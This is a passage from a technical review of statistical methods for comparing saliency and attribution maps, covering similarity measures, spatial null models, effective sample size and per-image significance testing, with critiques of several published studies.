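Recent papers show that the result still depends heavily on the measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested a vision transformer that produces its own saliency map along with its prediction. After full randomisation, the map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, which would normally suggest that almost nothing had changed. But the rank correlation was negative, and the overlap of the top 10% of patches was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

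Cosine similarity doesn't subtract the mean, so two smooth maps without negative values always score high. The strips (22, 18, 22, 18, 20) and (22, 22, 18, 18, 20) have a Pearson correlation of 0 but a cosine similarity of 0.99. In the same test, the cosine similarity for integrated gradients fell to 0.628. Anyone relying on cosine similarity alone would conclude that the transformer's own map failed and might not notice that its ranking had changed completely.

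*FedXCrop* (2026) compared Grad-CAM with SmoothGrad on 40 images from four classes of apple leaf. The table gives the average Spearman correlation with the original map.

| Layers with random weights | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Also the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Also blocks 14–17 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Also blocks 10–13 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Also blocks 6–9 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
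| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

*FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails because low-level image structure determines much of its map, but the results support a weaker conclusion. SmoothGrad's maps changed little while only the top of the network was randomised. Their correlation fell from 0.81 to 0.32 when blocks 14–17 were randomised too, so the maps must depend on learned weights in those blocks. With the whole network randomised, the gap between the methods was only 0.08. These results fit the argument that a map can legitimately keep the structure of layers that are still trained.

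Other papers cite the criticism but follow it only in part. *Playing the network backward* leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' results, yet reports the Spearman correlation of absolute values. Binder and colleagues extend their noise argument to Spearman correlation and warn specifically against absolute values. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the randomisation test as a supplementary check, but again treats the score as a ranking by describing the setting with the lowest similarity as performing best.

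Sarpong and Commey call the test necessary but not sufficient. A method that passes can still be useless for a practical task, as the example of random numbers shows. Passing is not always necessary either, because a high score after partial randomisation can be correct.

### Rules for figures

A figure can't replace a measurement, but it can show readers what a score looks like. These rules prevent the most common ways of misleading them:

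- **Use the same levels and colour scale in every panel.** Apply the same scaling formula to all the maps first, since different methods produce values in different units. Zhao and colleagues' results show that a separate lowest level for each map can hide excess coverage in one and reveal more of the object in another.
- **State the levels and the scaling in the caption.** "Contours at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of each map's maximum" is enough for a reader to work out what is missing. The caption should also mention any smoothing, cap or histogram equalisation.
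- **Show signs if the maps have them.** A scale with one colour for positive values, another for negative values and a neutral colour at 0 would reveal the sign changes that a heatmap of absolute values conceals.
- **Choose the images at random.** Give the size of the set and the random seed. If two methods agree on only 10 of 100 images, an author can easily fill four panels with agreeing pairs, but a random draw would produce four such pairs about once in 19,000 attempts. An alternative is to show the images at fixed points of the ranking by score, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles.
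- **Print the scores beside the pictures.** Include the average over the whole set, so that readers can see whether the examples are typical. For signed maps, give the signed correlation as well as any score based on absolute values.
- **Add a panel from a randomised network.** It shows how much of the visible pattern remains without any learning. An edge image of the photograph is a cheaper substitute.
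- **Ask several people if the claim is about appearance.** They should not know which method produced which map, and the paper should report how often they agreed. In Xia and colleagues' experiment, one question in five had no clear majority, so a single author's impression of similarity is weak evidence.

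## How much similarity chance alone would give for one pair of maps

A correlation of 0.3 between two smooth attribution maps may reflect real agreement about the image or coincidence. To judge which is more likely, a researcher needs a null model, a stated way of producing pairs of maps that are related only by chance. A score is evidence of agreement if the null model rarely produces one as high. Null models differ in how they define chance, so the same pair of maps can pass one test and fail another.

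### Why the ordinary p-value fails

Statistics software usually prints a p-value beside a Pearson correlation. This is the probability of getting a correlation at least as far from 0 if the two variables are unrelated. The software calculates

t = r√((n − 2)/(1 − r²))

from the correlation r and the number of observations n, and looks up t in a standard distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. The calculation assumes that the n observations are independent.

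Suppose two Grad-CAM maps have a correlation of 0.05 after enlargement from 7×7 to 224×224. Treating the 50,176 pixels as independent gives t = 11.2 and p ≈ 4 × 10⁻²⁹. But each map contains at most 49 independent values, and n = 49 gives t = 0.34 and p = 0.73, so the correlation is no evidence of agreement.

At the usual 5% level, any correlation beyond ±0.009 is significant in a test with 50,176 observations. The correlation between two unrelated maps with 49 independent values each would exceed that limit about 95% of the time. The correct limit for such maps is ±0.28.

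The cause is spatial autocorrelation, the tendency of neighbouring pixels to have similar values. Enlargement creates a lot of it, but maps made at full resolution have some too, because objects cover many adjacent pixels. A common measure is Moran's I, which compares each pixel with its neighbours:

I = (n/W) ΣᵢΣⱼ wᵢⱼ(aᵢ − ā)(aⱼ − ā) / Σᵢ(aᵢ − ā)²

Here wᵢⱼ is above 0 only if pixels i and j are neighbours, and W is the sum of all the weights. If each pixel's weights add up to 1, strip A (6, 3, 1, 0, 0) has an I of 0.5. Rearranging its values to (6, 0, 3, 0, 1) gives −0.5. A large map of unrelated values has an I near 0, and a Grad-CAM map enlarged to 224×224 has an I very close to 1.

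Geographers have dealt with this problem for more than a century. Arthur (2024), in *A General Method for Resampling Autocorrelated Spatial Data*, compares maps of wealth and lottery spending in the French departments of the 1820s and 1830s. Their correlation is 0.49. The ordinary test gives a p-value of 0.0000016, while a test that allows for autocorrelation gives 0.002, which is still significant but more than a thousand times larger.

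Shuffling the pixels of one map many times and recalculating the correlation doesn't show how much similarity chance alone would give, because shuffling destroys the autocorrelation and so compares a smooth map with noise. Among ten pairs of other French statistics, shuffling gives p-values below 0.05 for seven in Arthur's table (six according to the text). Only two pairs stay below 0.05 when the reshuffled maps have the original autocorrelation.

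### Effective sample size

One remedy keeps the t-test but replaces n with the number of independent observations that would make chance correlations vary by the same amount. Osorio, Vallejos and Cuevas (2016), in *SpatialPack*, describe such a test, which Clifford, Richardson and Hémon published in 1989 and Dutilleul later refined. It has four steps:

1. Sort all pairs of pixels into classes by the distance between them.
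2. In each class, estimate how strongly the paired values are correlated within map a and within map b.
3. Multiply the two estimates for each pair of pixels and average the products over all n² pairs, which include each pixel paired with itself. The result, σ², estimates the variance of the correlation between two unrelated maps.
4. Calculate the effective sample size, M = 1 + 1/σ², and use M in place of n in the t-test.

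If neighbouring pixels are unrelated, only the n pairs of a pixel with itself contribute, so σ² = n/n² = 1/n and M is almost exactly n. If the map is instead a 7×7 grid of unrelated values, each repeated over a block of 32×32 pixels, then each pixel is perfectly correlated with the 1,024 pixels in its block, including itself. This gives σ² = 1,024/50,176 = 1/49 and M = 50. Dutilleul's version, which also allows for the means being estimates, gives exactly 49.

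Because step 3 multiplies the estimates, autocorrelation in one map affects the correction only to the extent that the other map is autocorrelated too. If a smooth Grad-CAM map is compared with pure noise, the products are 0 except where a pixel is paired with itself, so M stays close to n. Two Grad-CAM maps therefore need a much larger correction than a Grad-CAM map and a very noisy gradient map.

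The null hypothesis is that the two maps come from unrelated random processes. The test assumes that each process has normally distributed values, the same mean everywhere, and a correlation between pixels that depends only on their distance. Attribution maps often violate all three assumptions. For example, the values in a map with one bright spot on a black background are far from normally distributed, and maps that are usually brighter in the middle don't have the same mean everywhere.

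The method is also limited to Pearson correlation. Arthur points out that it doesn't extend easily to more complicated statistics, which would include IoU, SSIM and the earth mover's distance. It can be slow, too. Osorio and colleagues needed about five seconds for two 64×64 images, and two 224×224 maps have 150 times as many pairs of pixels. Running the test on the original 7×7 or 14×14 grid avoids most of this computation.

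### Shifting, rotating and mirroring one map

A researcher can also shift one map by a random distance relative to the other and recalculate the score. After many such shifts, the p-value is the share of positions, including the original one, that score at least as high as the original position. This works with any similarity measure. Ecologists have used the same method to test whether two species grow in the same places. Roxburgh and Matsuki, in *The statistical validation of null models used in spatial association analyses*, list random shifts among three null models for patchy species.

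The null hypothesis is that the pattern could equally well have landed anywhere in the frame. Shifting keeps the map's values and shapes, so it needs no assumption of normality. However, it does assume that every position in the image is equivalent, and the borders break this assumption. When strip A moves one pixel to the left, its peak leaves the picture, and the researcher has three choices:

- **Wrap around.** The lost pixel returns on the right, which gives (3, 1, 0, 0, 6). All five values remain, but the peak and its slope are now at opposite ends.
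- **Fill with zeros.** This gives (3, 1, 0, 0, 0), which has lost 60% of the total attribution.
- **Crop.** Only the four overlapping pixels enter the comparison. In a 224×224 map, a shift of 112 pixels both across and down leaves a quarter of the image, so scores for large shifts vary more.

Wrapping around is usually the best of these because every shift uses the whole map, but it creates a seam where unrelated edges meet.

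The number of shifts also limits how small the p-value can be. Strips A and D have a correlation of 0.96, for which the ordinary test gives p = 0.008. That correlation is the highest among the five possible wraparound positions, so the shift test gives p = 1/5 = 0.2, the lowest value possible for strips this short. For a 7×7 grid the minimum is 1/49, or about 0.02. Enlarging the map first adds more positions, but most of the new ones are almost the same as their neighbours.

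Shifting one map can also help explain a low score. The correlation between strips A and B is 0.04 in place and 1 after moving B one pixel to the left. A low score that rises sharply after a small shift suggests that the maps contain the same pattern in slightly different places.

A more serious difficulty is centre bias, the tendency of maps to be high near the middle of the image whatever the image shows, often because photographers put their subject there. Suppose two unrelated photographs both produce a round Gaussian spot in the exact centre of the map. Shifting either map lowers their correlation, so the original position ranks first out of 50,176, and p is 0.00002. The test correctly detects that the spots coincide, even though the photographs share only their composition.

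Rotating a map about its centre leaves a central spot in place, so rotation removes this false alarm. A square map and its mirror image can each be turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees without interpolation, but this gives only eight arrangements and a minimum p-value of 0.125. Rotation also treats up and down as equivalent, which is doubtful for landscapes with the sky at the top.

### Surrogate maps with the same autocorrelation

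Instead of moving a map, software can generate new ones that are equally smooth but otherwise random. These are called surrogate maps. On a rectangular image, a well-established way to make them is Fourier phase randomisation:

1. Split the map into waves of different lengths and directions.
2. Keep the strength of each wave but move it by a random amount.
3. Add the waves together again.
4. Replace the new map's values with the original ones in the same rank order, if the distribution of values matters.
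5. Compare the surrogate with the other map, and repeat the process, for example 999 times.

If k of the 999 surrogates score at least as high as the real map, the p-value is (k + 1)/1,000. The null hypothesis is that the real map is a random draw from all maps with this autocorrelation and is unrelated to the other map. As with shifts, the researcher can use any similarity measure.

The method assumes that autocorrelation describes all the structure that matters and is the same throughout the image. A map with one compact spot breaks this assumption. The random movements scatter the waves that formed the spot, leaving bright and dark patches all over the surrogate. Step 4 restores the original values but doesn't gather them in one place, so the surrogates may look unlike anything the attribution method would produce. Fourier waves also wrap around at the borders, so opposite edges of a surrogate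 match even if those of the original don't.

Arthur's method shuffles the map's values instead of using waves, then repeatedly makes small changes that bring Moran's I closer to the original. On simulated 40×40 maps, it produced about the right number of false positives, almost matching a test based on how the maps had been made. Above an I of roughly 0.7, the results began to depend on the algorithm's settings, and very smooth maps produced too many false positives. Arthur therefore doesn't recommend the method in that range, which rules it out for enlarged Grad-CAM maps.

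### What brain imaging found

Brain researchers often compare two maps of the cortex, such as maps of gene activity and tissue thickness. These maps are smooth for both biological and technical reasons. The researchers' tests of null models use a different kind of map from saliency maps, but the statistical problem is the same.

Researchers can check a significance test by running it on thousands of pairs of artificial maps that they know are unrelated. At the 5% level, a sound test should call about 5% of these pairs significant. Markello and Misic (2021) compared eight spatial null models this way in *Comparing spatial null models for brain maps*. Tests that ignored autocorrelation produced far too many false positives. The spatial null models produced fewer, but still too many, and their performance varied.

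*Null map performance*, a benchmark in the documentation of the brain-mapping package NiSpace, uses the same approach with 500 pairs per condition. Shuffling produced false positives in 60–70% of pairs at realistic levels of smoothness. By the benchmark's estimate, the maps have roughly ten effective degrees of freedom, whether they have 70 regions or 400. This is consistent with the false-positive rate, because with 200 regions the usual threshold for significance is a correlation of about 0.14, and chance correlations with ten degrees of freedom exceed it about two-thirds of the time.

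Two papers from 2025 tested the most popular method, the spin test. It projects the cortex onto a sphere, turns the sphere by a random angle and projects the result back, much like a wraparound shift on a flat map. Bazinet, Liu and Misic (2025), in *The effect of spherical projection on spin tests for brain maps*, found that the test gave the intended 5% false positives at every level of smoothness for maps generated on a sphere. For maps generated on the folded cortex, the rate rose with smoothness, because projection stretches some distances and compresses others. The more a map's Moran's I differed from that of its rotated copies, the higher its false-positive rate (r = 0.76).

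Bazinet and colleagues then removed the rotations that distorted distances most. Discarding 77.5% of the rotations lowered the rate to about 5%, but the remaining maps may resemble the original too closely, which would make real relationships harder to detect.

In *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation through random rotation*, Koussis, Pang and colleagues (2025) proposed an alternative called eigenstrapping. It breaks a brain map into standard patterns, from coarse to fine, and randomly mixes those of similar fineness, much as Fourier randomisation moves waves. They compared it with the spin test and with BrainSMASH, which shuffles a map and then smooths it to restore its autocorrelation. They tested 1,000 unrelated pairs of maps at each level of smoothness, and the table gives the share that was significant under each method.

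| Null model | Smooth maps (level 2) | Very smooth maps (level 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenstrapping | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| Spin test | 7.4% | 12.3% |
| BrainSMASH | 29.2% | 36.3% |

The comparison somewhat favours eigenstrapping, because Koussis and colleagues adjusted its number of patterns to the smoothness of the simulated maps, using only three to eight at the highest level, but chose the BrainSMASH settings by eye. Even eigenstrapping produced too many false positives on maps smoother than level 3. It also lost power on smooth maps, where strong correlations arise by chance so often that a real one no longer stands out.

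The choice of null model can change the conclusion. When Koussis and colleagues compared a map of gene expression with a map of cognitive function, the p-value was 0.008 with BrainSMASH, 0.062 with the spin test and 0.39 with eigenstrapping. *Recommendations for spatial nulls*, another page from Markello and Misic's project, suggests running several null models and reporting all the results, but gives no rule for combining them.

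The spin test doesn't apply directly to attribution maps, because a photograph is flat and has edges. But it has a missing-data problem similar to the border problem. The cortex has a gap where it meets the rest of the brain, and rotation moves this gap onto the map, so the comparison leaves out the points the gap covers.

For data that don't fit on a sphere, the toolbox paper *BrainSpace* recommends Moran spectral randomisation, which also breaks a map into patterns of different smoothness and randomises how they combine. NiSpace uses it by default and found false-positive rates close to 5% at realistic smoothness. But on very smooth maps, two or three patterns account for most of the variance, so reversing their signs at random produces only about eight distinct maps, too few for a reliable p-value.

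Very smooth maps caused problems for every method, and enlarged Grad-CAM maps are very smooth. None of these studies tested attribution maps, so their false-positive rates suggest a risk for such maps but don't measure it. A researcher can run the same check by taking attribution maps of unrelated images, shifting each one at random with wraparound to remove centre bias, and testing 1,000 pairs. If the test is valid, about 50 pairs should have a p-value below 0.05.

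### Comparing with maps of other images

Surrogate maps don't have centre bias, so two real maps may easily score above this baseline just because both are bright in the middle. A different baseline uses real maps of the wrong images. Suppose a researcher has 100 photographs and makes a Grad-CAM map of each with two networks. Comparing every map from one network with every map from the other gives 100 matched pairs, in which both maps are of the same photograph, and 9,900 mismatched pairs.

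In an invented example, the networks' maps have an average correlation of 0.62 when they come from the same photograph (matched pairs) and 0.55 when they come from different photographs (mismatched pairs). Only 0.07 of the correlation is therefore specific to the image. A paper that reported only the 0.62 would make the agreement seem to depend on the image much more than it does.

The same table of scores gives a p-value for a single photograph. The researcher compares one network's map of that photograph with the other network's maps of the remaining 99. If five of these score at least as high as the matched pair, p is (5 + 1)/100 = 0.06. The null hypothesis is that the correct photograph matches no better than any other. The test assumes that the photographs come from the same collection and that all the maps were prepared in the same way. To assess whether the average gain of 0.07 would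 hold for new photographs, the researcher needs a test over the whole set.

Cerf, Harel and colleagues applied this idea to human gaze in *Decoding what people see from where they look*. They took the fixations of nine people who had viewed a photograph and scored them against predicted gaze maps of that photograph and of randomly chosen others. A trial succeeded if the correct photograph's map scored highest. With one wrong photograph in the comparison, a map that marked faces identified the correct one in 69% of 441 trials, compared with 50% by chance. With 31 wrong photographs, it did so in 17%, compared with 3% by chance.

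Cerf and colleagues argue that without such a comparison, a model can raise its score by predicting places where people look in every image. Their photographs made this harder because the faces and objects were never in the centre. They also left out each viewer's first fixation, which was always central.

The test still depends on the underlying measure. With one of the maps, accuracy fell from 79% for a single viewer's fixations to 66% for all nine viewers together, although more data should help. Cerf and colleagues suggest this was partly because their measure recorded only whether anyone had looked at a spot, not how often.

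The mismatched maps must come from the same sources as the matched ones. In the gaze data of Bylinskii and colleagues, described earlier, a blurred spot in the centre had a correlation of 0.38 with the true fixation map, while the fixation map of another image had a correlation of 0.20. Because the spot is the same for every image, its own mismatched pairs would also average 0.38, so its image-specific agreement is 0. Using 0.20 as the spot's chance level would wrongly give an agreement of 0.18.

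Mismatched scores also rise when the collection contains near-duplicates or when every object is in the middle of its image. Two networks that both correctly highlight a centred bird may then score barely above the mismatched pairs. Chest X-rays have a similar problem because they all show the same anatomy in the same place. Elangovan and Ting's IoU of 0.78 for InceptionV3 would be easier to interpret beside the IoU between maps of different patients.

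### Why the baselines give different answers

Each null model keeps some properties of real maps and removes others. Agreement that comes from the properties it keeps counts as chance.

| Null model | Keeps | Removes |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled pixels | the map's values | all spatial structure |
| Wraparound shifts | values and shapes, except at the seam | position in the frame |
| Quarter turns and mirror images | values, shapes and distance from the centre | direction from the centre |
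| Surrogate maps | autocorrelation | shapes and position |
| Maps of other images | the method's usual texture and centre bias | anything specific to the image |

In the invented example, suppose 95% of surrogate maps have correlations between −0.3 and 0.3. The average of 0.62 is then far above what smoothness alone would produce, but only slightly above the 0.55 for unrelated photographs. This is because the networks' maps share a pattern that is mostly the same for every photograph.

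A shared pattern of this kind can matter. For example, two networks might both diagnose X-rays from a hospital's label in the top corner. Their maps would agree as well for different patients as for the same one, so their agreement would not exceed the mismatched-image baseline. It would be well above the surrogate baseline, though, and a developer would want to know that. Shifted or surrogate maps are the right comparison for testing whether two maps highlight the same places at all, but testing whether the networks respond to the same content in a particular picture requires maps of other images.

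### An upper reference

Two networks that rely on exactly the same features may still score below 1, because their maps also contain noise. The similarity between repeated runs of the same method gives a more realistic maximum. In the invented example, the researcher could retrain each network with a new random seed and compare its old and new maps of the same photographs.

Suppose the first network's maps have a correlation of 0.90 with those of its retrained copy, and the second network's 0.60. If both networks share one underlying pattern and add independent noise to it, the expected correlation between them is

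√(0.90 × 0.60) = 0.735

The observed 0.62 then lies 38% of the way from the mismatched baseline to this maximum, since (0.62 − 0.55)/(0.735 − 0.55) = 0.38. This percentage is only a rough guide, because when the baseline and maximum are close together, a small error in either changes it a lot.

The upper reference should include the same sources of variation as the comparison. Retraining suits a comparison between networks, but it would be too lenient for two attribution methods applied to one network, because neither map then varies with the training seed. Repeated runs are better for methods with a random component, such as LIME or SmoothGrad. The plain gradient gives the same map on every run, so the similarity between runs is always 1. Adding slight noise to the image shows how stable the gradient map is.

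For comparisons with human gaze, the upper reference is how well one group of people predicts another. In the data of Bylinskii and colleagues, one viewer's fixation map had a correlation of 0.53 with the true fixation map, so a network that scores 0.50 does about as well as a single person. The reference is higher for larger groups because their maps contain less noise. If maps from two halves of the viewers have a correlation of 0.60, the Spearman-Brown formula estimates the correlation between two groups of the full size as 2 × 0.60/(1 + 0.60) = 0.75.

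## Testing a claim over a set of images

To test a claim about a kind of image, a researcher calculates one similarity score per image for each comparison and treats these scores as the data. A test on one pair of maps can't show that two attribution methods agree in general. The number of independent scores limits how much the study can show.

### What counts as one observation

The unit of analysis is whatever a repeat of the study would need a new sample of. For a claim about photographs, the unit is the photograph. A hundred maps of 224×224 pixels contain about 5 million pixels but come from only 100 photographs. A test on the pooled pixels could give a tiny p-value even if a few unusual photographs produced the whole effect.

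If each patient contributes several X-rays, the patient is the unit of analysis, because scores from the same patient tend to be similar. If each patient has m images and any two of a patient's scores have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of observations is the total number of images divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 100 patients, five images each and ρ = 0.6, the 500 images are equivalent to about 147 independent ones. The simplest solution is to average each patient's scores and analyse the 100 averages.

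Adding images doesn't make up for having too few of another sampling unit, such as readers. In the gaze study by Stefani and colleagues, one radiologist read all 1,083 chest X-rays, so the comparison with gaze applies only to that radiologist.

### Summarising the scores

An average correlation of 0.5 can mean that all the scores are close to 0.5, or that half are 0.9 and half are 0.1. A histogram distinguishes these cases. If there is no room for a histogram, the median and quartiles show the typical score and how much the scores vary.

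A confidence interval for the mean doesn't show how much scores vary between images. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), which compares attribution methods by a faithfulness score, reports an average of 65.8 for SmoothGrad on one vision transformer, with a 95% interval from 64.1 to 67.3. The standard deviation is 16.7, so a single image could easily score 50 or 80.

Some researchers average correlations through Fisher's transformation:

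z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

Fisher's method transforms each correlation to a z value, averages the z values and converts the result back to a correlation. For correlations of 0.9 and 0.1, the z values are 1.47 and 0.10, and their average converts back to 0.66. The direct average is 0.50. Fisher's method is useful when several small samples estimate one underlying correlation, because it makes their errors roughly normal. But the true agreement between maps varies from image to image, and the direct average describes that variation more plainly.

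The transformation also gives near-perfect scores enormous weight. Correlations of 0.999 and 0.1 have a Fisher average of 0.96, and a correlation of exactly 1 makes the average 1 whatever the other scores are. A paper should therefore state which average it uses.

### Average maps can hide disagreement

Another shortcut is to average each method's maps over all images and correlate the two averages. This can give the opposite answer to averaging the per-image correlations. Suppose one method produces strip A for the first image and C for the second, while another method produces C and then A. The correlation is −0.73 on both images, but both methods have the same average map, (3, 1.5, 1, 1.5, 3), so the correlation between the averages is 1.

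The reverse can also happen. Suppose two methods agree exactly on each of five images, and the five maps are the wraparound shifts of A. The correlation for each image is 1, but both average maps are flat, so the correlation between them is undefined.

The correlation between two methods' average maps shows whether the methods tend to assign importance to the same part of the frame. In photographs with centred objects, the methods may do so without agreeing on any particular picture.

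### Testing paired scores

To test which of two methods produces maps closer to human gaze, a researcher can score both methods on each image and use the difference between the two scores. Pairing the scores removes variation that both methods share, such as some images being difficult for any method. For N images, *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) gives the standard error of the average difference as SD_d/√N, where SD_d is the standard deviation of the differences. The repository applies this formula to questions for language models, but it is the same for images.

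Pairing the scores by image can make the confidence interval much narrower. Suppose two methods' scores each have a standard deviation of 0.20 over 100 images, and their correlation is 0.8. If the average difference is 0.04, the unpaired 95% interval is −0.015 to 0.095 and the paired one is 0.015 to 0.065, so only the paired analysis shows a clear difference.

A paired sign-flip permutation test works as follows:

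1. Subtract one method's score from the other's on every image.
2. Average the differences.
3. Reverse the signs of the differences in every possible combination, and average them each time.
4. Count the combinations whose average is at least as far from 0 as the real one. Their share is the two-sided p-value.

The null hypothesis is that the two methods are interchangeable on each image, so each difference was equally likely to have the opposite sign. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, lists all the sign combinations for up to 12 items and draws a random sample of them for larger sets.

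Suppose eight images give differences of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.28, all in favour of the same method. There are 2⁸ = 256 combinations of signs. Only the observed combination and its reverse have averages this far from 0, so p = 2/256 = 0.008. With five images, the lowest possible p-value is 2/32 = 0.06, so the result can never be significant at the 5% level.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test replaces the sizes of the differences with their ranks, which limits the influence of extreme values. For the eight images, it also gives p = 0.008. If the largest difference were −0.28 instead of 0.28, the sign-flip test would give 0.34 and the Wilcoxon test 0.20. If only the smallest difference changed sign, both would give 0.016. The Wilcoxon test is a test of the median, as researchers often describe it, only if the differences are symmetric around the median.

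A bootstrap interval shows how large the difference is, which neither p-value does. The software draws eight images at random with replacement, averages their differences, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the averages run from about 0.07 to 0.18. This interval is somewhat too narrow, as bootstrap intervals tend to be with so few images. The usual interval, based on the t-distribution, runs from 0.05 to 0.20.

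With hundreds of images, even a modest difference can give a tiny p-value. When Aksoy compared attribution methods on 500 skin lesions, the Wilcoxon test for XRAI and integrated gradients gave p = 1.51 × 10⁻⁸³, with a reported effect size of 0.108. The usual approximation can't give a p-value below about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸³ for 500 images, so XRAI must have scored higher on almost every image. Reporting the percentage of images on which it scored higher would have shown this more clearly.

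*What Pixels Are Enough?* pairs its scores by image and reports bootstrap intervals from 10,000 resamples. It chooses between a paired t-test and a Wilcoxon test after testing whether the differences are normal and the variances are equal. A paired t-test doesn't need equal variances, and choosing the test before seeing the data is simpler.

| Data | Method | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Two scores per image | Sign-flip permutation | The methods are interchangeable on each image under the null hypothesis |
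| Two scores per image, with some extreme differences | Wilcoxon signed-rank | The differences are symmetric under the null hypothesis |
| Any summary that needs an interval | Bootstrap over images | At least a few dozen independent images |
| Three or more methods on the same images | Friedman test on the ranks within each image, then corrected paired tests | The images are independent |
| Images crossed with seeds, networks or raters | Mixed-effects model | Several seeds, networks or raters |

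### Images crossed with seeds or raters

Many studies repeat the same images with several training seeds or show them to several people. Their scores have two sources of shared variation. If dᵢₛ is the difference between two methods on image i with seed s, a mixed-effects model describes it as

dᵢₛ = δ + uᵢ + vₛ + eᵢₛ

Here δ is the average difference, uᵢ is the part specific to the image, vₛ is the part specific to the seed, and eᵢₛ is the remainder. With I images and S seeds, the variance of the estimated δ is

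σᵤ²/I + σᵥ²/S + σₑ²/(I × S)

Suppose the three standard deviations are 0.10 for images, 0.05 for seeds and 0.10 for the remainder. With 100 images and three seeds, the standard error is 0.031. Treating the 300 scores as independent gives about 0.009, less than a third of the correct value. Using 10,000 images would only reduce the standard error to about 0.029, because the variation between seeds would still be averaged over just three of them.

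Three seeds are also too few to estimate the variation between seeds reliably. The researcher can train more networks or limit the claim to the three already trained.

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) uses 200 images for each of three seeds and analyses them as 600 samples per group, with unpaired tests. The comparison of model sizes depends on three training runs per size if each seed is a separate run, or on one network per size if the seeds only select the images. Either way, a sample size of 600 overstates the evidence about model size, although it may suit a claim about the particular networks tested.

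### What a tiny p-value treated as independent

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) compared gradient maps from three kinds of network. One was trained normally, one was trained adversarially (on images altered to mislead it), and one was trained adversarially with a smoothing step inside the network. Each of 65 graduate students rated maps of 20 images from each kind of network, 60 maps in all. They used five-point scales for whether the map explained the decision sufficiently and whether they trusted the classification.

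Sufficiency ratings averaged 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. A one-way ANOVA, which tests whether several groups have the same mean, gave F = 200.38 and p = 7.82 × 10⁻⁷².

Bhusal and colleagues don't state the unit of analysis, but a reader can work it out. For three groups, the p-value of a one-way ANOVA is exactly

p = (1 + 2F/ν)^(−ν/2)

where ν is the number of observations minus 3. The published F and p fit ν = 837, or 840 ratings, which is 280 for each kind of network. The trust ratings give the same number.

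The test therefore can't have used one average per student, which would give 65 observations for each kind of network. It doesn't match the full set of ratings either, since 65 students rating 20 images would give 1,300. The published means and standard deviations also don't fit the test result, because with 280 ratings per kind of network they would give an F of about 141.

The Wilcoxon tests also can't have used students as the unit. With 65 paired differences, one per student, the lowest possible exact p-value is 2/2⁶⁵, or about 5 × 10⁻²⁰, but the study reports 9.79 × 10⁻⁴¹ for the comparison between ordinary and adversarial training.

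Ratings by the same student aren't independent, since some people give higher ratings than others and may also react more strongly to noisy maps. Ratings of the same image aren't independent either, and a mixed-effects model with students and images would account for both kinds of dependence. The preference for smoothed maps over those from ordinary training would probably remain, because a gap of 1.25 points is large. But the trust ratings for adversarial training with and without smoothing differ by only 0.06 points (3.14 against 3.08), which hardly matters in practice even though the published p-value is 3.24 × 10⁻¹¹.

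*XSPLAIN* (2026), by contrast, uses its 51 respondents as the unit when it compares confidence ratings for three explanation methods. The Friedman test gave χ² = 2.872 and p = 0.24 for the first item. The reported effect size, W = χ²/(n(k − 1)), is 0.028, which is consistent with n = 51 respondents and k = 3 methods. The bootstrap intervals also come from resampling respondents instead of individual ratings.

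### Testing against a fixed benchmark

Some claims concern a single set of scores rather than the difference between two sets. *CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) tests whether an attribution method produces different maps for different classes. For each correctly classified image, it makes one map for the network's top class and one for its second choice, then calculates the overlap between their top 5% of pixels. The method is considered class-sensitive if a one-sided Wilcoxon test indicates that the median overlap is below 50%.

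The paper that introduced CASE tested six methods on four networks trained on ImageNet. CASE passed with all four networks (p < 0.0001). Grad-CAM passed only with DenseNet, and had p-values of 0.87 or more with the others.

Williamson and colleagues call the 50% threshold lenient but don't explain why they chose it. Two random sets of this size would share 5% of their pixels, so a method can pass with an overlap nearly ten times what chance would produce. The threshold is equivalent to an IoU of ⅓. With enough images, a method with a typical overlap of 48% would pass with a tiny p-value and one with 52% would fail with a p-value near 1, although a user could hardly tell the two methods apart. Reporting the median overlap with an interval would be more informative than reporting the p-value.

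The right amount of overlap also depends on the classes. If a network gives similar scores to two breeds of dog, its evidence for both may be in the dog's face, and faithful maps for the two breeds should then both highlight the face. Maps of random numbers, however, would pass the test easily, with an overlap of 5%. CASE has an advantage by design, because it removes the part of the gradient that a class shares with the three classes the network most often confuses it with. The class with the second-highest score will often be one of those three.

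When a coarse 7×7 map is enlarged to 224×224 pixels, the top 5% covers about two and a half grid cells, so the overlap can fall from almost complete to almost nothing when the peak moves by a cell or two. Scores that cluster near 0% and 100% are rarely symmetric around 50%, so the Wilcoxon test may not be testing the median. A sign test, which only counts the images below 50%, would avoid this problem.

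The results also depended on the layer. All six methods passed with DenseNet's last convolutional layer. When Williamson and colleagues used the network's final normalisation layer instead, only CASE and Score-CAM passed, and the other four failed with p-values of 1.

The overlap would be easier to interpret alongside the two references described earlier. Here, those would be maps for the same class from slightly noisy copies of the image, and maps of different images.

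### Showing that maps are alike

A non-significant difference isn't evidence that two methods are equivalent, because a small or noisy study can miss even large differences. Williamson and colleagues also measured how far the network's confidence fell after they removed the top 5% of pixels. They found no significant differences between CASE and the other methods on ResNet, which they interpret as comparable performance. A confidence interval, calculated from the published averages and p-values, would be a better check.

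| Comparison with CASE | Average difference in confidence drop | p-value | Approximate 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM on ResNet | 0.006 | 0.29 | −0.003 to 0.016 |
| Grad-CAM on ConvNeXt | 0.013 | 0.35 | −0.010 to 0.037 |

The comparison on ConvNeXt has the higher p-value but is consistent with a much larger difference. If differences of up to 0.02 don't matter, the ResNet result shows that the two methods are equivalent, while the ConvNeXt result is inconclusive.

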